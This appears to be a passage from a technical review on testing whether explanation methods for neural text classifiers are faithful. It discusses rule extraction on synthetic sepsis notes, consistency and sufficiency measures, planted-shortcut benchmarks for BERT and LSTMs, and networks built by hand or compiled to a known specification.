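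If the gold terms were a reliable standard, we would expect the network that followed the labelling rule best to match them best. The opposite result could mean that gradients explained the larger network badly. It could also come from the gold terms, which Sushil and colleagues acknowledge are noisy. A network doesn't have to rely equally on every term in the rule, and it has to use other words, such as "negative" or "exclude", to recognise negation. We can't tell from the overlap score alone which explanation is right.

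### One recovered rule beside the original

The poster prints a rule that predicted "septic" for 17,466 training documents and agreed with the network on all of them. It has 11 clauses. Three require a strongly positive skipgram, and the other eight require a skipgram to be absent:

| Labelling rule | Clauses of the recovered rule | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions an infection | "infection" is strongly positive | Close |
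| It does not negate the infection | "no infection", "no infection .", "negative infection", "evidence infection ." and "to exclude" are absent | Covers some common forms of negation |
| It mentions at least two responses | "hyperglycemia" and "altered" are strongly positive | Names one particular pair |
| It does not negate those responses | None | Missing, or implied by "strongly positive" |
| (No such condition) | "or of infection", "fungal infection other" and "of infection in the" are absent | None |

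Anyone who knows the labelling rule will recognise it here ("altered" comes from "altered mental status"). The skipgram "evidence infection ." probably comes from sentences that end in "no evidence of infection".

One clause that differs rules out the phrase "to exclude", whatever the doctor wants to exclude. A note with a confirmed infection would therefore fail it if the note also mentioned a scan "to exclude fracture". Another clause is redundant, because any text that contains "no infection ." also contains "no infection". The three clauses without a counterpart could equally be fragments of longer negated lists or accidents of the rule learner's search.

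The labelling rule accepts any two responses, whereas the recovered rule contains "hyperglycemia" and "altered". UNRAVEL's rules join conditions with "and", so the list can express "at least two" only by including every pair. With six possible responses it would need 15 rules, and each would also have to handle negation. Even a perfect rule list for a network that had learnt the labelling rule would therefore be longer and messier than the rule itself.

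Another printed rule predicts "non-septic" when "tachypnea", "meningitis", "urinary tract", "endocarditis" and "hyperglycemia" are all absent. It covered 16,015 training documents and matched the network's prediction on every one. If Sushil and colleagues used 80% of their documents for training, the training set would have contained about 16,000 of the 20,000 documents without infection or response terms. The rule therefore seems to do little more than pick out those documents. It describes the network's output correctly, but it doesn't test whether the network learnt to handle negation or count responses.

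Sushil and colleagues judged by reading how closely the explanation rules resembled the labelling rule. Accordingly, Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021) call the explanation rules "qualitatively interpretable" in the published version of the paper, *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*. But a reader who already knows the labelling rule can easily see it in an untidy list. A stricter test would give the list to someone who doesn't know the labelling rule and ask them to write it down. They might identify the infection and its negation, but would probably struggle to infer that any two responses are enough.

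### A labelling rule and a learnt rule

Recovering the labelling rule does not prove that an explanation is faithful unless the network learnt that rule. Sushil and colleagues do not make the argument that follows, but their numbers support it.

Because the labelling rule produced the labels, a network's accuracy is the share of documents on which it agrees with the rule. This is also the fidelity the rule would have as an explanation of the network. For the network with 92.00% accuracy, the rule would differ from the network's output on 800 of every 10,000 documents, while UNRAVEL's list would differ on only about three. UNRAVEL's lists imitate all four networks better than the labelling rule does.

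A method that returned the labelling rule perfectly would therefore score perfectly on recovery and still be wrong about the network in 3.5% to 8% of cases. These include all the network's mistakes, which a hospital would most want to understand. Some differences between the recovered and original rules may accurately describe what the network learnt imperfectly. For example, if the network had wrongly learnt to treat "to exclude" as a denial of infection wherever it occurs, the clause would describe the network correctly, and its mismatch with the labelling rule would count in UNRAVEL's favour.

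High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network learnt every part of the rule either. For example, if nearly every document that mentions an infection also mentions several responses, a network could ignore the requirement of two responses and only check whether the text negates the infection. If only 3 labels in 100 depended on the requirement, this network could still be 97% accurate.

There is some evidence that the documents were like this. About 34,300 of the 70,000 documents were septic. The recovered rule applies only when "hyperglycemia" and "altered" both occur, yet it covers 17,466 of the training documents alone, about half the total number of septic documents. If each document had mentioned two responses chosen at random from six, any given pair would have occurred in only one document in 15. Many documents must therefore have mentioned the same responses, and they probably mentioned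 more than two. If so, few labels would have depended on whether the count reached two.

The two strongly positive words suggest that the network responded to signs of inflammation, but they don't show that it required two signs. A network that required only one, or became more confident with each additional sign, might produce the same rule on these documents.

The low overlap for the most accurate network could have a similar cause. If most of the difficult cases depend on whether the infection is negated, the network would do best to concentrate on the sentence about infection and give less weight to the responses. A faithful explanation would then rank many of the gold terms low. This is only a possibility, and it would not explain the low overlap if the gradient scores had also missed the infection terms.

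The artificial data make it easy to test whether the network has learnt that sepsis requires more than one response. A researcher can build documents with an infection and exactly one response, label them by the rule and run the network on them. If the network calls them septic, it has not learnt the requirement, and an explanation of the network that includes the requirement is wrong. Checking that a network has learnt what its designers intended is especially important when they plant a cue in the training data.

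### Fidelity without the right reasons

A rule can have high fidelity, meaning that its outputs match the network's, without being faithful to how the network produced them. In documents where "hyperglycemia" and "tachypnea" nearly always occur together, a network might rely on "tachypnea" while the rule uses "hyperglycemia". The rule would have almost perfect fidelity on these documents but give the wrong reason for the network's outputs. It would also fail to match the network on a note that mentioned only one of the two words. Jacovi and Goldberg raised the same problem when they questioned whether models with the same predictions must reason alike.

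Another difficulty is that UNRAVEL calculates its features from the same network that the rules have to imitate. Unlike a feature that records whether the note contains the word "infection", the feature "'infection' is strongly positive" describes what the network did with the word, which in an LSTM depends on the rest of the note. The features can therefore carry information about the prediction into the rule learner.

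For example, a network might label the note "infection present" as septic and the note "infection excluded" as not septic, with a score for "infection" that is strongly positive in the first note and weakly positive in the second. The rule "if 'infection' is strongly positive, then septic" is right for both notes, but it doesn't mention "excluded", the word that changed the network's output. A doctor who read the rule would learn that "infection" matters, but could not use the rule to predict the output for a new note without running the network and calculating a gradient.

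The leak would be worse if the gradient were always taken for the predicted label. With two labels the probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\frac{\partial\, p(\text{non-septic})}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t} = -\frac{\partial\, p(\text{septic})}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}$$

Suppose the word "infection" pushes every note towards "septic", including notes that the network classifies as "non-septic". The word's score would be positive when the network predicted "septic" and negative when it predicted "non-septic". The sign alone would reveal the prediction, so a rule based on it would have perfect fidelity without explaining anything. Using the gradient for "septic" in every document avoids this problem, but the scores would still depend on context.

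Some of this dependence is legitimate, because an explanation of a network should contain information about the network, and a method that ignored its gradients could not distinguish two networks that made the same predictions. But the high fidelity could come either from an accurate account of how the network combines phrases or from scores that already contain the answer. Comparison with the baseline doesn't show which, because the baseline has no gradients.

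The baseline is also weaker than it could be. The labelling rule, which also uses only the text, agrees with the networks on 92% to 96.5% of documents, but the baseline agrees on only 76% to 85%. A better search, with features that capture negation well, might find text-only rules that come much closer to UNRAVEL. So the gap of 13 to 23 points between UNRAVEL and the baseline can't measure how much the gradients revealed about the networks.

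A simple control would be to replace every "strongly positive" in UNRAVEL's finished rules with "present" and measure fidelity again. If fidelity stayed near 99%, the rules would describe which texts the network classifies as septic in terms a reader could check. If it fell to 80%, most of the remaining information would be in the levels. The printed rule about five absent terms would be unaffected because it uses no positive levels, but the rule with "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" might be affected.

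### Whether the same explanation means the same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a way to test explanations without a known labelling rule. They treat an explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for an image that a classifier labels "savannah", and check whether the classifier gives the same label to other inputs with that property.

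Their framework has two measures. Consistency looks at the inputs that receive the same explanation and asks how often they also receive the same prediction. Sufficiency looks at all the inputs that have the property, even if the method explains some of them differently. This is not the sufficiency of a deletion test, because nobody removes any words. If an image contains a zebra and a baobab tree, and the method's explanation is "contains a baobab tree", the image still counts towards the sufficiency of "contains a zebra". For an input x with prediction f(x) and explanation e(x), the measures are

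$$m^c(x) = \Pr\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\right]$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\right]$$

where x′ is another input drawn from the data. An example from a table of personal data shows the difference. Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors to explain why a model predicted that one man earned at most $50,000. The method gave the same explanation for 2,364 people in the test data, and the model made the same prediction for all of them, so consistency was 1. But 7,438 people met the conditions in the explanation, and the model predicted a low income for only 7,049 of them, so sufficiency was 0.95.

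The measures can be applied to a decision list by treating the rule that fires as the explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that consistency falls short of 100% by at most twice the error rate of the best guess at the prediction from the explanation alone. UNRAVEL's lowest fidelity was 98.26%, so the best guess from that list's rules is wrong at most 1.74% of the time, and the list's consistency on the same documents must be at least 96.52%. The measures would therefore add little evidence for UNRAVEL beyond the fidelity score.

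Sufficiency is more demanding than consistency. For example, the first rule in a decision list might be "if 'no infection' occurs, non-septic" and the second "if 'infection' occurs, septic". The second rule may be consistent, since documents with "no infection" never reach it. But "infection" also occurs in those documents, so the condition is not sufficient for "septic" on its own. A reader who treats one rule from the list as a general truth about the network can mistake its condition for a sufficient one.

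Measuring sufficiency requires telling whether an explanation applies to another input. Dasgupta and colleagues call an explanation intelligible when this can be done from the input alone, without using its true or predicted label. This condition exposes label leakage that fidelity can hide. "No infection" meets the requirement easily because anyone can look for it in the text. "'Infection' is strongly positive" fits less well because checking it requires the network's gradient.

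An explanation method can be perfectly consistent and still give words the wrong scores. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. But this shows only that the prediction can be recovered from the explanation. If someone swapped the scores of two words in every explanation, the totals would stay the same and the method would still be perfectly consistent.

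The framework also runs into trouble when no explanation occurs twice. In a test on short film reviews, Dasgupta and colleagues compared four ways of highlighting words for a linear classifier:

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the classifier | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
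| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ranking is sensible for the first three. However, highlighting the whole review should by definition score 1 on both measures, since identical reviews get identical predictions. It scored zero because every review was different, and explanations that occur only once add nothing to the estimate. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when explanations are unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful method from one whose consistency and sufficiency are only 0.5.

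Heatmaps with exact scores are nearly always unique, so the framework can't verify them unless they are first made coarser. On the income data, rounding SHAP's scores to one decimal place raised estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95. UNRAVEL's five levels and its rules also make explanations coarser. A rule that covers only seven documents is hard to check, unlike rules that cover thousands. Even when decision trees' own explanations were perfect, Dasgupta and colleagues needed 4,300 examples before the estimate for a tree with 2,048 endpoints reached 0.9.

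Both measures depend on the data as well as the model. An explanation for an animal classifier might safely leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the income data into two populations, Anchors had the highest consistency in one (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). We therefore can't infer UNRAVEL's fidelity on real notes from its fidelity on documents assembled from 17 separate sentences, even for the same network.

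### Rules from real hospital notes

Sushil and colleagues also applied their method to classifiers of real notes, where no labelling rule exists. Sushil's (2020) talk *Lessons learned from clinical language processing* showed some of the resulting rules. One predicted "septic" whenever the skipgram "sepsis major surgical" scored highly, and it matched the network's output in all 209 cases. Another used "chief hypotension major" when "complaint : sepsis" was absent, and it matched in all 169 cases.

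These odd-looking skipgrams probably come from the headings of a hospital form, in which the chief complaint comes just before a section on major surgical procedures. "Chief hypotension major" would mean that the patient's main complaint was low blood pressure. If so, the skipgram gives information that the word "hypotension" alone does not, since the word could occur anywhere in a note. It also suggests that the classifier may depend on the layout of one hospital's forms and would work less well elsewhere.

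The classifiers were not very accurate, with F1 scores for sepsis of 0.41 on discharge notes and 0.27 on the last note before discharge. Rules can match a poor classifier's predictions as closely as a good one's, so their fidelity gives a doctor no reason to trust the diagnosis.

A rule from the group's earlier work on predicting deaths in hospital is harder to interpret. It predicted death when two medical concepts, "physical examination" and "pregnancy with medical condition", both scored highly, and it matched the network's prediction in 221 of 222 cases. This makes little medical sense. The network may have learnt a chance pattern in the data, or the rule learner may have found a combination that merely coincided with what the network actually used. With the constructed sepsis data, a researcher could at least compare the rule with the source of the labels.

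Sushil thought some of the learnt patterns matched medical knowledge, while others reflected biases from a small dataset or the way the task was set up. She also warned that explanations produced after training "are not 100% accurate" and suggested building models that produce explanations while they classify.

### Finding a rule through training examples

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) uses a known labelling rule to test a different kind of explanation, which shows the user training examples that influenced a prediction. One of its tasks is to recognise spam text messages with a BERT-based classifier.

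Their rules have the form "if condition c is true, the label is 1". Suppose the rule is that any message with a phone number is spam. A training message with a phone number follows the rule if its label is spam and breaks it if its label is not. To explain a new message with a phone number, a good method should return both followers and breakers, because both could have affected what the classifier learnt about phone numbers. Nematov and colleagues call the share of such examples correctness:

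$$\text{Cor}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t:\,c(t)}\left[\frac{|\{e \in E(t) : c(e)\}|}{|E(t)|}\right]$$

Here t is a message that meets the condition, and E(t) is the set of training examples that the method returns for it. If four of the five returned examples contain a phone number, correctness for that message is 0.8.

A program can calculate this score, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a recovered rule resembles the original. But the method doesn't have to state the rule. Four messages with phone numbers may also share a greeting, a price and a link, and the user still has to work out which of these features mattered. UNRAVEL attempts the harder task of stating the rule, which is partly why its output is harder to score.

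A method could also get a high score without finding what influenced the classifier, because a simple search for training messages that resemble the new one would often return other messages with phone numbers. AIDE first keeps only training examples with unusually large estimated influence, but then chooses among them by giving similarity to the new message a weight of 0.8 and influence a weight of 0.2. Showing that the influence estimates contribute to correctness would require comparing AIDE with a search that uses similarity alone.

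Like the sepsis experiment, the score can measure faithfulness only if the classifier learnt the rule. In the procedure that Nematov and colleagues follow, researchers verify this, for instance by measuring the classifier's accuracy. The sepsis networks show why overall accuracy may not be enough. If most messages with phone numbers also contain other obvious signs of spam, a classifier could ignore the phone numbers and still be right nearly every time. A better test would use messages that contain a phone number but otherwise look harmless.

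## Planted shortcuts and networks whose workings are known

The sepsis networks may not have learnt the whole labelling rule, so an explanation could differ from that rule and still describe the network correctly. Bastings and colleagues reduce this problem by planting a much simpler rule in real data and checking that a network follows it before they test any explanation. The planted rules imitate shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

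### A protocol in six steps

Suppose a developer wants to know which explanation method would reveal that a sentiment classifier depends on a single odd token. The protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut. For example, the token "#0" could mean that a review is negative and "#1" that it is positive.
2. Copy some real reviews, insert one of the tokens at a random place in each copy, and give the copy the label that goes with the token, regardless of the review's opinion. Add the copies to the original training data. Also build a test set in which every review contains the shortcut.
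3. Train two networks of the same design, one on the mixed data and one on the original data. They should do about equally well on ordinary reviews.
4. Run both networks on the shortcut test set. The first should be right nearly every time and the second about half the time.
5. Use each explanation method to rank the words in the test reviews by their relevance to the first network's predictions.
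6. Measure how close the shortcut tokens are to the top of each ranking.

The fourth step supplies the ground truth. The labels of the copies are unrelated to the original words, so a network that ignored the inserted tokens could only guess. The networks trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on every shortcut test set, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger but lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

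### Three kinds of shortcut and two scores

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. In this table, "#c" stands for a special context token:

| Shortcut | Rule | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" or "#1" determines the label | A #0 moving film | 0 |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if "#c" also occurs | A #0 moving #c film | 0 |
| Ordered pair | The label depends on which of the two tokens comes first | A #1 moving #0 film | 1 |

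The second and third kinds imitate cues made up of several words, such as "3 out of 10" in a film review. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, to teach the network that one token is not enough.

They score each ranking in two ways. Precision at k is the share of the top k words that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

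$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}$$

D is the set of test texts. The other score is the average rank, which is how far down the list someone has to read to find every shortcut token. For the ordered-pair text "A #0 moving and #1 funny film", two invented methods might produce these rankings:

| Ranking, highest score first | Precision at 2 | Rank |
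|---|---|---|
| #0, funny, #1, moving, film, and, A | 0.5 | 3 |
| #0, funny, moving, film, and, A, #1 | 0.5 | 7 |

Both methods rank one of the two tokens at the top, but a developer using the second method would have to read the entire list to find the other token.

### Results for BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across these three datasets. Random rankings scored at most 0.10.

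| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
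| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, was the best method for BERT. It found nearly every shortcut token, even in long reviews. The mean of the same gradient worked badly. Like the sum, the mean depends on how the network stores its embeddings.

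Multiplying the gradient by the embedding found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but for BERT it put the planted token first in only 29% of the short sentences. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision scores for BERT, and averaging over 1,000 steps instead of 100 did not help. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised the scores in most cases, but they remained well below those of the gradient norm on nearly every dataset. A baseline of padding tokens (normally used to make texts the same length) scored up to 0.81 for single tokens in short sentences but only 0.10 to 0.14 for ordered pairs.

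LIME's precision also depended on its settings. For single tokens in Wikipedia comments, raising the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 increased its precision for BERT from 0.67 to 0.98. For the token-in-context shortcut in short sentences, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the token for unknown words, compared with 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT had seen the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while learning the task. This is the same out-of-distribution problem that affects deletion tests.

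Precision alone can make a method look more useful than it is. For BERT and the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews, LIME's precision was 0.77, fairly close to the gradient norm's 0.87, but its average rank was 97, compared with 2 for the gradient norm. So when LIME missed one of the shortcut tokens, it could rank that token far down the list.

Bastings and colleagues think that bad settings explain some poor results in other work. For example, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in film-review sentences only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to averaging the gradient. Averaging is probably only part of the explanation, because it scored 0.41 in Bastings and colleagues' own experiment on the same dataset. They also trained each network only once, so small gaps in the table may not be meaningful.

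### A gap in the accuracy check

As with the sepsis rule, high accuracy doesn't show that a network learnt every part of a shortcut. In the ordered-pair test set, the first planted token is always enough to predict the label, so a network that used this token but not the second would be right every time. In the token-in-context test set, every text contains "#c", so a network could score 100% without using that token. The ordinary test texts contain no planted tokens, so they would not reveal either mistake.

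The single tokens inserted into the original training texts should discourage the network from learning these incomplete rules, but the reported accuracies don't measure whether the network learned them anyway. If a network used only one of the two tokens, a faithful explanation might rank the other low and so have a precision of 0.5.

For the LSTM, the gradient norm scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on both two-token shortcuts, about what we would expect if the network used only one of the tokens. But multiplying the gradient by the embedding scored at least 0.81 on ordered pairs, so it must have ranked both tokens highest in at least 62% of the texts. That would be hard to explain if the LSTM ignored one of them, so the low score on ordered pairs is more likely due to a flaw in the gradient norm. The evidence is weaker for the token-in-context shortcut, where the other methods scored lower than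 they did on ordered pairs. Running the network on texts with only one of the two tokens would show directly whether it uses both.

### Other ways to plant a cue

Three other experiments also plant a rule, but they differ in what they change and what they leave alone:

| Experiment | Texts | Labels | Check on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | New tokens in added copies | Set by the shortcut in the copies only | Near 100% with the shortcut data, 50% without |
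| Data Staining | Unchanged | Changed for texts with two chosen words | At least 90% agreement with the rule on those texts |
| Semi-natural datasets | Existing words replaced throughout | Reassigned at random, then matched to the replacements | Accuracy above what the original words allow |
| AIDE | Unchanged for two rules, French messages added for the third | Mostly set by the rule, with deliberate exceptions | Accuracy on texts that the rule covers |

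In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) train a classifier to make a known mistake. A program picks two words at random, such as "charger" and "weekend", and finds every review that contains both. If most of these reviews are positive, it labels them all negative. The researchers then explain the trained classifier's predictions on test reviews whose labels the rule reversed, and count how many of the two words appear among an explanation's top one to five words.

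This design uses ordinary words in ordinary texts, but other words may give the same information. If "charger" nearly always occurs with "battery", the classifier could learn to use "battery" instead, and an explanation that faithfully pointed to "battery" would lose points. Sippy and colleagues therefore repeat the test with different random words and use the scores only to compare methods. They calculate that if two words are perfectly correlated, a single rule has a one in four chance of unfairly favouring one method over another, and the chance of this happening in all n repetitions is (1/4)ⁿ.

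This calculation treats each method's choice between the correlated words as a coin toss. But a faithful method would consistently name the word the classifier used, while a poor method might prefer the word in the planted rule. Repetition would not remove this bias. The problem may be modest in this data, because no two words had a correlation above 0.62 and the ground-truth explanations of the tested logistic regressions and decision trees always contained the planted words.

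Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid the problem by making the original evidence unreliable. They keep each label with probability r and reverse it otherwise, so a classifier of two classes that uses only the original features can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

With r = 0.5, the original features are useless for predicting the new labels. The researchers then add a cue that matches those labels. Any classifier whose accuracy clearly exceeds p*, the best possible without the cue, must be using it.

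Randomising the labels matters because a network may not use a cue even when it predicts the label perfectly. An earlier study paired pictures of dogs and birds with different backgrounds and assumed that a correct explanation would mark the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could do well using the animal alone, the background alone or both, so whether an explanation marked the background was not a reliable test of its correctness.

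In their text experiment, they changed every article in positive beer reviews to "the" and every article in negative ones to "a". The classifier, a recurrent network with an attention layer, was more than 97% accurate, which would be practically impossible on their 1,000 test reviews without using the articles. But articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

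Zhou and colleagues also created reviews in which only the articles in the first half matched the label, while those in the second half were chosen at random. In one training run, nearly all the attention went to the informative articles, which alone would have made attention look like an excellent explanation. But across 11 runs, their average share of attention was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. This variation is a good reason to want repeated runs from Bastings and colleagues as well.

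Two-part models that select a rationale before they classify did better. When all the articles were informative, all but one of these models selected almost only articles, and the exception tended to pick the first few words. When half the articles were uninformative, the rationales also included some of the uninformative ones, so a reader would wrongly conclude that they affected the label.

To test AIDE's choice of training examples, Nematov and colleagues planted three rules in a set of text messages. One labels French messages as spam, another labels short messages with a question mark as spam, and the third labels messages with four consecutive digits as legitimate. They deliberately left about a fifth of the matching messages with the opposite label.

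AIDE's lists consisted mostly of messages that followed or broke the planted rule, with scores between 0.80 and 0.99. RelatIF, another method based on estimated influence, scored between 0.10 and 0.59. Nematov and colleagues think it did badly because it leaves out training examples that are hard to fit, such as the planted exceptions. The classifier was 83% to 92% accurate on messages covered by the rules. This is weaker evidence that it learnt the rules than the near-perfect scores reported by Bastings and colleagues, although the planted exceptions make perfect accuracy harder to reach.

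### Networks built to a specification

Even when researchers plant a cue, training determines how the network uses it. They can control this more closely by choosing a simpler task or setting the weights themselves.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. If a network calculates 5 − 2 = 3, the natural relevance scores are 5 and −2, with zero for every other input. Unlike most tests with planted tokens, this one checks the size and sign of the scores as well as their order. The network learns its weights in the usual way, but it must use both numbers to give accurate answers for arbitrary pairs.

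Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods Using White-Box LSTMs*, set the networks' weights by hand instead of training them. The networks perfectly solved simple tasks on strings of symbols, and their calculations were fully known. All five explanation methods Hao tested failed to produce the expected heatmaps.

But even knowing exactly how a network works does not always tell us what its heatmap should look like. For example, Shapley values and deletion scores differ for the classifier that needs only one of the words "fever" and "infection", so a researcher who expected one set of scores would mark the other as wrong. The arithmetic task avoids this ambiguity because addition and subtraction give each number a separate share of the answer.

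Compilers have extended the idea to transformers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short, readable programs, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each token occurs, into the weights of a transformer. The researcher then knows what each part of the network does. These networks are very different from trained ones, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of transformers trained to follow known calculations internally while keeping unrelated components from affecting the output. Researchers mainly use both projects to test methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They could also help to test relevance scores for words, subject to the same ambiguity.

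Bastings and colleagues object that results from wholly artificial data or hand-built networks may not hold for real datasets. They compromise by making the network learn an ordinary task along with the shortcut, but this makes it less certain how the network reaches its answers. Researchers have made a similar compromise with language models, fine-tuning them on known preferences and then asking them about those preferences.

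### From planted cues to natural ones

A developer using these results has to assume that a method which finds "#0" would also find a natural shortcut, such as an actor's name. This may not hold, because the planted tokens are new and their embeddings come only from texts in which the researchers inserted them, whereas BERT learnt the embedding of a name from a huge amount of ordinary text. The difference could matter most for methods that multiply the gradient by the embedding, because their scores depend on the embedding directly. The protocol also works with existing words, as long as no training text contradicts the rule, but Bastings and colleagues did not report results for such words.

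Natural shortcuts also compete with real evidence. A review that contains "3 out of 10" is usually full of complaints, and a classifier can use both. Zhou and colleagues show what this does to the answer key. When the original labels survive with probability r, and a classifier with accuracy p relies on the planted cue, the cue's share of the total Shapley value satisfies

$$\text{share} \geq \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

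For a perfect classifier with r = 0.5, the share must be 1. With r = 0.8 it can be anything from 0.7 upwards, and with r = 1 anything from 0.5 upwards. The more informative the original features are, the less precisely we know what a correct explanation should be. Planted experiments are clearest when the cue is the only useful evidence, but that is also when they least resemble natural data. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by testing texts whose planted label contradicted the original one, and found very similar results.

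The form of the planted rule can favour particular methods. In Data Staining, a simple method that removes words one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal changes the output most, generally did better than LIME and SHAP on the more complex classifiers. Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the method ignores interactions between words, while their rule requires two words together. But deletion handles this kind of interaction well, as the "fever" and "infection" example showed. If either word had been enough for the rule, the method could have missed both.

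The scoring can favour a method too. The planted tokens in a single-token test always support the prediction, so the L2 norm isn't penalised for being unable to tell support from opposition. With the ordered pair "#0 … #1", the network might treat "#1" as weak evidence for label 1 that the earlier "#0" outweighs. A faithful signed method would then rank "#1" near the bottom, and the precision score would count this as an error. This can't be the main reason multiplying by the embedding failed on BERT, because that method also failed on single tokens, but it could distort comparisons between methods with similar scores.

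Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, tested more directly whether the choice of known evidence changes which method looks best. She used sentences in which a language model needed certain earlier words to produce the next one, rather than planting cues. These words included the subject or another grammatical clue for choosing a singular or plural verb, and a book's title for naming the main character. The table shows what share of the preceding tokens someone would have to read, starting from the highest score, before reaching a piece of this evidence, so lower values are better.

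| Evidence | Model | Gradient, L1 norm | Gradient × embedding | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, artificial sentences | Llama 2 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| | Mistral | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Grammar, model-written sentences | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| | Mistral | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Book title | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| | Mistral | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The L1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, worked better for grammar than multiplying the gradient by the embedding. Both methods were worse than random choice for book titles. On a third model, OLMo, neither clearly beat random choice with any of the three kinds of sentence. Serrano concludes that the evidence in a test should be similar to what the method will have to find in practice.

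The grammar and book tests differed in more than the type of evidence. For grammar, the methods explained why the model preferred one form of the verb over the other, while for books they explained the name without comparing it with an alternative. The book sentences were also longer. Serrano compared the shorter half of the book sentences with the longer half and found that length did not account for the difference in results, but she did not separate the effect of the type of evidence from the effect of explaining a choice between alternatives.

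Serrano's results are more reassuring about artificial text. The artificial grammar sentences were often nonsense and were much less predictable to the models than the models' own output, but her recommendations stayed the same on more natural sentences. But for Llama 2, the large gap between the two methods almost disappeared on those sentences. Unnatural text may therefore exaggerate a method's advantage even if it doesn't change which method does better.

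### Why failing an easy test matters

Zhou and colleagues call their experiments "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of software. Failing such a test shows that something is wrong with an explanation method, but passing does not prove that the method works, because it may fail a slightly harder test. On the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the embedding found every single-token shortcut, but its precision for the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews was only 0.35.

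Failure on a simple shortcut is stronger evidence than success. The shortcut is a single planted token that decides the label, has no synonyms and can occur anywhere in the text. If a method often ranks ordinary words above this token, a developer has little reason to expect it to find a subtler cue in the same kind of network. Anyone who still wants to use the method needs to explain why natural words should be easier to detect. The unusual embeddings of new tokens might be one reason, but a developer could test this by planting an existing word instead.

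This argument assumes that the network learnt the intended rule, so it is strongest for single tokens and weaker for pairs. It also applies only to similar networks and settings, since the method that failed on single tokens in BERT was perfect on them in the LSTM, and a different baseline greatly improved integrated gradients on some datasets.

Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run. Before explaining the network they care about, developers would train another one that is certain to use a known feature, then check whether their chosen method finds that feature. They can use the protocol of Bastings and colleagues for this, with their own data, type of network and settings. But they have to guess what kind of shortcut to plant. Developers would have learned little from a dry run with a single token about the classifier of hospital notes that seemed to depend on the order of headings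 in a form.

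## Testing explanations that a language model writes about itself

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer in fluent sentences, either after answering or as a chain of reasoning before it answers. Neither kind of explanation contains relevance scores, so a program has no ranking of words to use in a deletion test or to check against a planted token. The explanation may also use words that were not in the input.

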